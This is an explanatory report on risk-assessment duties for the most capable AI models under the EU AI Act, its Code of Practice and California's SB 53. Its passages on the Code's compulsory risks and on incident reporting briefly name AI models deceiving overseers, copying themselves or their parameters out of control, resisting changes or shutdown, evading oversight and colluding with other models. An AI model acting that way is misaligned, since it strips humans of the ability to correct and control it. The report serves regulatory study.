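# Risk-assessment duties for the most capable AI systems

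## What a risk-assessment duty is and whom it binds

A risk-assessment duty is a legal obligation to work out what harm a product could do, reduce that harm, and keep a record that others can check. Makers of medicines and aircraft have had such duties for decades, but developers of artificial intelligence came under them only recently. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI across the whole economy, has required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks. A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks and be built into many products by other firms. California and South Korea also have binding laws.

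Public bodies use these models too, under separate rules, some of which are laws and some only advice. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A company assesses risk when it tests whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and so does a welfare office when it checks whether its software treats claimants fairly. But they look for different harms and have very different information.

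### A laboratory, a software firm and a ministry

A single example can explain the vocabulary. A laboratory trains a model, a software firm builds an office assistant on it, and a ministry buys the assistant for its staff.

The laboratory has produced a model, which is a very large set of numbers (the parameters, which training adjusts) and a specification of how to calculate with them. The firm turns the model into an AI system by adding a window for typing questions, and perhaps a link to the ministry's documents and a filter for unwanted answers. Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, makes the same distinction. It says that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, normally count as systems because, as the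 European Commission (the EU's executive) points out, they usually have some form of interface around a general-purpose model.

The legal distinction between models and systems is less clear than this suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, searched official and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. The AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them.

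Two of their cases show why the distinction between a model and a system matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. Its developer, OpenAI, got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, but the data may well have stayed in the model, where a remedy aimed at the system could not remove it.

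The AI Act assigns duties by role. Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or body, including a public authority, that uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. So the laboratory is the provider of a model, the firm is the provider of a system, and the ministry is a deployer. The Act calls the firm a "downstream provider" because it builds a model into its product.

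An organisation can hold more than one role, or move from one to another. A laboratory that sells its own chatbot is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. A ministry that has an assistant built to order and puts it into service under the ministry's name is the provider of that system. The firm could also become the provider of a model by retraining the laboratory's, but only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for such models. If the laboratory has expressly excluded use in the EU, a firm that brings the model in anyway takes over the provider's role, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

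Most of the provider's duties start with "placing on the market", which means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time.

### The parts of a duty

Any risk-assessment duty, for AI or for anything else, has the same eight parts. A trigger determines who must assess and when. A list of risks specifies which harms the assessor must look for, and a method specifies how to look for them. Mitigation is what the assessor must do to reduce the risk, and a further rule determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The last three parts are a record, a reader who receives it, and a sanction for anyone who does not comply.

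The table covers Article 55 of the AI Act, which binds providers of models "with systemic risk" (the Act's upper tier), and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53. The figures for European fines come from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page.

| Part | AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Providing a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above a threshold of training computation | Training a model above a higher threshold; the heavier duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
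| List of risks | Large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
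| Method | State-of-the-art model evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Capability thresholds that the developer defines for itself |
| Acceptable risk | No rule in the article | No rule in the statute; the developer describes how it reviews risk before release |
| Mitigation | Reduce systemic risks; protect the model against cyberattack | Apply the mitigations in the developer's own framework |
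| Record | Documented tests; reports of serious incidents | A published framework; a published report with each new model; incident reports |
| Reader | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers; national authorities where appropriate | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and for risks from internal use |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million | Civil penalties |

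Neither legislature specified how much risk is too much. In California, a large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and not make materially false statements about it. The state can therefore hold a company to the risk limits the company has set. Under the text as written, though, a company that sets lax limits and follows them has done most of what the law requires.

There is a serious argument for writing a law this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma: making rules too early may entrench policies that do not work, but making them too late leaves people unprotected. The companies also hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design the safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. The argument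 depends on how good that verification is, and Ziosi and colleagues think California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The lists of risks also differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Suppose the ministry's assistant wrongly rejects thousands of benefit claims. California would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident kills people or destroys property. In the EU, it plainly affects fundamental rights, but it counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older software can make the same mistake. European law deals with this harm further down the supply chain, with the firm and the ministry.

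### Statutes, codes, orders and guidance

It is easy to mistake a binding document about AI risk for a non-binding one, because both tend to have numbered paragraphs and use the word "should" often.

The AI Act and SB 53 are statutes, so they bind everyone they cover, with or without consent, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

Article 55 of the AI Act is short and general, and the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail. A provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets its obligations until the EU has a harmonised standard, a formal technical norm that would carry a presumption of compliance. A provider that declines to sign the Code does not have to follow its procedures, but it is still bound by all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

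An internal order, such as Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, is an instruction from the centre of a government to its own departments. It can require a ministry to assess an AI assistant before using it. It does not bind the laboratory or software firm that developed the assistant, though the ministry can write the same requirements into its contract with the firm.

Guidance is not legally binding, but ignoring it can still be expensive. The Commission says its guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it will base its enforcement on them. A laboratory may read the Act differently, but it should expect to defend its reading in court.

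Binding risk-assessment duties are the exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found at least one provision on risk assessment in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions it covered. The binding law it describes is in the EU and South Korea; provisions elsewhere mostly recognise risk assessment without requiring it. Even in the EU, according to the study, the most detailed procedures for models bind only the companies that have signed the Code. Only three of the provisions it catalogued apply to deployers.

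### Assessing a model and assessing a use

Why not have one assessment, done once, by whoever knows most? The trouble is that nobody in the chain knows enough.

When developers built software for a single task, they knew what it was for and often worked on it with the customer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with general-purpose models, many of whose eventual uses are hard or impossible for the developer to foresee. The developer can test whether its model knows how to culture a pathogen, but not whether a particular ministry will use it to edit press releases or to rank asylum claims, or whether the official in charge will also read the files.

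The ministry knows all that but little about the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of the supply chain may be unaware of risks that others have built in. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' components interact, and so not appear until someone uses the system. More disclosure would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

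A software firm can build tools around a model that let it do things the bare model cannot. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant or agent that is significantly more capable than the model inside it. An assessment of the model alone would miss this difference. The paper proposes that providers of such systems run their own evaluations, while laboratories continue to test their models with the standard kinds of added software.

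The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary document, says that each party should take on the tasks for which it has the information, capability or opportunity, or substantially more of these than the others. For the laboratory, this means identifying foreseeable misuse and passing information down the chain. The firm and the ministry have to establish the context of use and manage the risks that come with it.

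Experts tend to hold developers responsible for AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median responsibility rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all of 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high on most of them. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high score does not separate who ought to act from who is able to. The results are decent evidence that experts want duties on developers, but much weaker evidence that those duties would be enough.

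The AI Act splits the work roughly along these lines, and each party's share depends on the use. If the ministry's staff use the assistant to tidy up their letters, the Act requires a risk assessment only from the laboratory, and only if its model is in the upper tier. If the firm sells the assistant for deciding who gets a welfare benefit, the system becomes "high-risk", the Act's label for systems with certain sensitive purposes. The firm must then assess the system before selling it, and the ministry must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Commission's reason for involving the ministry is that some risks to rights can be fully identified only in the context of use. These high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for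 sensitive uses of this kind.

In the meantime, the laboratory must give the firm documentation on what its model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and what kinds of data it was trained on. The laboratory's assessment of systemic risk goes to the AI Office instead. Confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office obtains under Article 55, so the ministry cannot count on seeing the most thorough study of the model its staff use every day.

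### The laws that bind developers in December 2026

The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). South Korea has a Framework Act from 2025 and an Enforcement Decree from 2026, and China has had rules for generative AI services since 2023.

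Two more American states have passed laws that do not bind anyone yet. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit obligations do not apply until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

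## How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models, 2021 to 2025

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated uses of AI, not models. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for others, such as ranking job applicants. A model with hundreds of possible uses, none of them chosen in advance, did not clearly fit this scheme.

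The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, began drafting provisions on "general purpose AI systems" in late 2021. Its December 2022 position would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the week before, and general-purpose AI soon went from a side issue to one of the main ones. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a stricter version, which would have required developers of "foundation models" (roughly the same as general-purpose models) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

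In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They argued in a joint paper that the risk lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. Model developers would follow codes of conduct and publish documentation, at first without sanctions. France and Germany also had domestic companies to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, both of which opposed regulating models. The argument for regulating applications works well for software that decides on welfare benefits, but badly when someone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because there is no regulated organisation between the model and the harm.

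The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament kept binding duties backed by fines, but the more demanding duties applied only to the most advanced models. Other developers got lighter duties, which were reduced further for open-source models. Codes of practice remained as a way to show compliance. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

At the time, only "a handful of companies" made models in the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Mistral, a leading European developer, may have joined them almost immediately with Mistral Large, released in February 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation used to train AI models, puts the model just above the tier's threshold, though this is a rough estimate based on the cost of training.

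### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In 2026 a dispute arose over whether this exclusion exempts a laboratory's unreleased models from the law.

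A developer cannot easily tell from this wording whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much computation.

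The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because the task is narrow. An unusually versatile model would meet the definition even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission confirms in the guidelines that this standard moves over time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it in 2026 without having changed.

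Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these high-impact capabilities. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to any of the interests already listed, from public health to society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

### Two routes into the upper tier

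Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of these go into the model's prediction, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The guidelines give the approximation as:

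C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, training takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is presumed to be in the upper tier.

The formula works for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters.

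A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example, the Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that it reaches half of that. At this rate, 10,000 such chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

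The computation total is cumulative, so it includes later fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them.

The second route, designation by the Commission, relies on seven criteria in Annex XIII. Three concern how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the amount of training computation (or, as a proxy, the cost, time or energy used in training). Two concern what the model can do. One covers the types of input and output it handles, including unusual ones such as biological sequences. The other covers its results in benchmarks and evaluations, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can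 use.

The remaining two criteria are the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU's internal market. The Annex presumes that impact to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, which is not many for a popular commercial model. Passing this threshold does not automatically put a model in the upper tier, since the Commission still has to make a decision. But the Commission could place a model of middling ability there, even one trained with well below 10^25 floating-point operations, because so many firms depend on it.

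### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the condition. Because developers book their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total during training.

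The guidelines call for an estimate accurate to within 30%. The 100-billion-parameter model above, at 9 × 10^24, is close enough to the threshold that an estimate within that margin could wrongly place it over.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and it cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

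The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the time the model met the condition. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

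A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it current.

### Is training computation the right measure?

The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The proxy's most basic weakness is that developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation. Epoch AI has some evidence of how loose the relationship is. It estimated the training computation of models from their benchmark scores alone, and its estimates differed from the known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but Epoch's estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. So computation tracks capability,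 but not closely enough to sort models near the threshold.

Reasoning models add a different problem, because the threshold covers only training computation. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many models have worked through intermediate steps before answering, and some of their ability comes from this extra computation at run time. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the training computation of o1 and o3 from their scores. It thinks the smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25.

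In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the computation the large model used to write private training text, but not the computation used to train the large model itself. If the small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, its training counts as 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold, even if training the large model took 10^26.

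The main defence of the threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, whereas benchmarks can't be run until the model exists. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, the Act's recitals rely on this reasoning. The Commission can therefore know about a model before its training ends. The estimate is also fairly easy to make, and crossing the threshold only creates a presumption, which the provider can rebut. If a small model turns out to be very capable, the Commission can designate it.

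That is a good argument for using computation as an early warning, but a weak one for keeping any particular threshold. It also depends heavily on the Commission being willing and able to find the capable models that fall below the threshold.

### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thinks fall below that threshold but could not rule out. The list includes GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. The developers are no longer just a few American laboratories, and now include Saudi Aramco, Huawei and ByteDance. Some of the models may not be on the EU market.

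That count stops at about mid-2025, so today's number must be considerably higher. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 will have passed it by the end of 2028.

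France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also support a revision. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law, through a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block.

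The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items it had put off. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update. That year's amendment changed other parts of the Act, but the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps the threshold at 10^25.

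Raising the threshold would answer the complaint that it catches too many models, but more small, capable models would fall below it. The relief would also be temporary. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26, ten times the present threshold, will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. Adding benchmarks would address more of the criticism, but the Commission would have to choose tests that stay meaningful as models improve and that developers cannot simply train for.

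### When a modified model gets a new provider

Suppose the software firm from the earlier example retrains the laboratory's model before building its office assistant. The firm becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the European Commission judges this by the one-third rule mentioned earlier.

For the model with 200 billion parameters, a third of the original training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to retrain it on 5 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tunes the model on 5 billion tokens of office documents uses a thousandth of that. If the laboratory has not disclosed the model's training compute and the firm cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

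A firm that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the modified version is too, and the firm has to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this limit. It set the limit there partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of any smaller modification, which is a demanding expectation. Removing a model's safety training can take very little computation, so a firm could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the limit of a third.

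### The duties of all providers and of the upper tier

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its requirements are mostly paperwork and do not include assessing whether the model is dangerous. A provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. It must also give firms that build on the model the information they need to do so, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content.

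Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the two on copyright and training content. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and make no money from access to it. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a licence that requires very large companies to negotiate separately does not count. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

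Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, adds four duties for the upper tier:

- Evaluation. The provider must test the model by standardised methods and document its attempts to make it misbehave. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), points out that this must happen before the model first goes on the market, and that either the provider's own staff or outside testers can do it.
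- Assessment and mitigation. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- Incident reporting. The provider must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The AI Office also counts major security breaches, including a case in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.
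- Cybersecurity. The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Evaluation and assessment are easy to confuse. An evaluation might show that a model can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Assessors then have to work out who could use that explanation, what else they would need, and how much harm might follow. The Code offers a procedure for doing this.

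The duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission takes to begin with the main training run. The Commission treats anything the same provider later does to the model as part of the same model. A provider that updates its model every few weeks must therefore maintain one continuing assessment, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions.

### When the duties began

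When the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a provider that was already training an upper-tier model for later release had two weeks to notify the Commission. The rules became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). On that date, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines.

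The August 2027 deadline for older models covers most of the models Epoch counted, if their developers offered them in the EU. Providers do not have to retrain these models or make them unlearn data if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must say so and explain why.

The extra time also covers later versions of an older model, because the guidelines treat a provider's improvements as part of the same model. A company that released a model in early 2025 and has kept improving it therefore appears to have until August 2027 to comply, however much better the current version is. A competitor that released a new model in September 2025 had to comply from the day of release.

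## How the EU code tells developers to assess risk, July 2025

The EU's legislators kept the wording of Article 55 broad so that it would still apply as the technology changed. European standards bodies would normally work out the details, but *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by the think tank interface, points out that this can take years. The Code provides those details in the meantime.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of all providers under Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it applies only to providers of upper-tier models. It contains ten commitments, each divided into measures. Commitments 1 to 4 set out how to assess risk, and the other six mostly cover how to reduce and report it.

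### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office picked thirteen independent experts, partly for their lack of financial interests, to chair four working groups and draft the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Nine of them wrote its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on model evaluation, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, chaired the group on governance. Two of the six vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Rajkumar co-founded it and Zacherl joined very early, according to Siméon Campos's talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

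Developers commented on the code in surveys and in their own workshops, but did not draft it. Academics, campaigners and governments also commented. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354 more.

The text changed considerably over three drafts. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had 22 measures, a list of six systemic risks and many open questions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) had 21 commitments and added key performance indicators, which were specific tests of whether a company had carried out each measure. In March 2025, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped the indicators and cut the commitments to 18, of which 16 applied only to the upper tier. The final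 version has ten commitments for the upper tier. The falling count exaggerates the change because the drafters merged some commitments, but dropping the indicators gave companies more freedom to decide what counts as good compliance.

In a statement reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine say they wrote these duties assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet them, and they urge the Commission to revise the compute threshold before it covers many more.

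### Legal status and signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. By 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

Under the Act, only harmonised standards give developers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it writes that signatories get the presumption. Signing still has considerable practical advantages. The Commission promises less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny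 and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The European Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

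Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code. In the summer of 2026 it accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). About 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July (CADE, 2026, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). No large Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code, although Huawei and ByteDance have models that Epoch AI puts above the compute threshold.

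Article 55 still binds these companies. CSET expects the Code to affect how they are treated too, because it indicates how thorough an assessment the Commission wants.

The AI Office chairs a task force that helps signatories apply the Code consistently. The task force first met in January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, OpenAI set out how its practices match the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

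### The Safety and Security Framework

Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across all its models. Several developers had already published similar policies voluntarily. The evaluation group METR (2025) has published a sample framework, with example wording and blanks to fill in, for companies without one.

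The most important part of a Framework is the company's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These normally include a scale of risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each tier. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether the company goes ahead with a model, the Framework must describe how.

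The company has to approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Once the Framework is in place, the company runs light tests, which can be automated, throughout a model's life. It runs them at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation. It also carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It does this before the model goes on the market and again if something seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, such as a new tool that extends what the model can do. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the assessment at least every six months.

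The company must also review the Framework at least once a year after release, checking whether it is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Commitment 2 requires signatories to identify the systemic risks of each model. Four are compulsory, however unlikely the company thinks they are:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model could enable an attack or an accident, for instance by making it much easier for people without training to develop such a weapon.
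- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for weaknesses in software.
- Harmful manipulation. The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

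Henry Papadatos, who had commented on drafts of the code, wrote in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's published policy at the time covered all four risks comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

A company must also look for other systemic risks. It starts with the five broad types of harm in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole, and lists the risks its model might plausibly pose under each. The Code suggests many to consider, including damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power, harm to animals and interference with democratic processes. The company must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's panel of independent scientists.

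The developer then examines where each risk on the list could come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities to consider, such as long-term planning and evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, or tendencies, such as making up facts or colluding with other models. It also lists 13 other sources, mostly to do with the model's circumstances, including the tools it can use, the number of users and how easily someone could steal it.

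Finally, the company keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. It has the most room for judgement here. For example, it could drop discrimination against job applicants by arguing that much weaker models discriminate too, but it can't drop any of the four compulsory risks.

For each risk that remains, the company writes one or more scenarios describing how the harm might come about.

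### From a scenario to an estimate

Commitment 3 covers analysis, which has five parts that may overlap and repeat.

The company gathers background information that does not depend on its own model. This could come from incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts or surveys of people the model might affect. For a biological risk, the company might ask how many people already have the skills to grow a pathogen, and what usually stops the others.

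The developer also runs model evaluations, which can be sets of questions, practical tasks or attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test can only find problems that its designers thought of.

In risk modelling, the company traces how the capabilities found in testing could lead to people getting hurt, including what an attacker would still need and what might stop the attack. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be numerical, such as a probability and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

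Papadatos considers risk modelling and estimation a major advance. Companies had typically tested for a capability and compared the result with a threshold, without estimating how much harm would follow. But the advance could turn out to be small, because a company can meet the formal requirement by writing "moderate" and explaining why, which tells the AI Office rather little.

The fifth part is monitoring after release. Suitable methods include collecting user feedback, paying people to report flaws and watching public forums for signs of misuse. The company uses the results to update its analysis, and may find that a risk it accepted before release is no longer acceptable.

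### What makes an evaluation good enough

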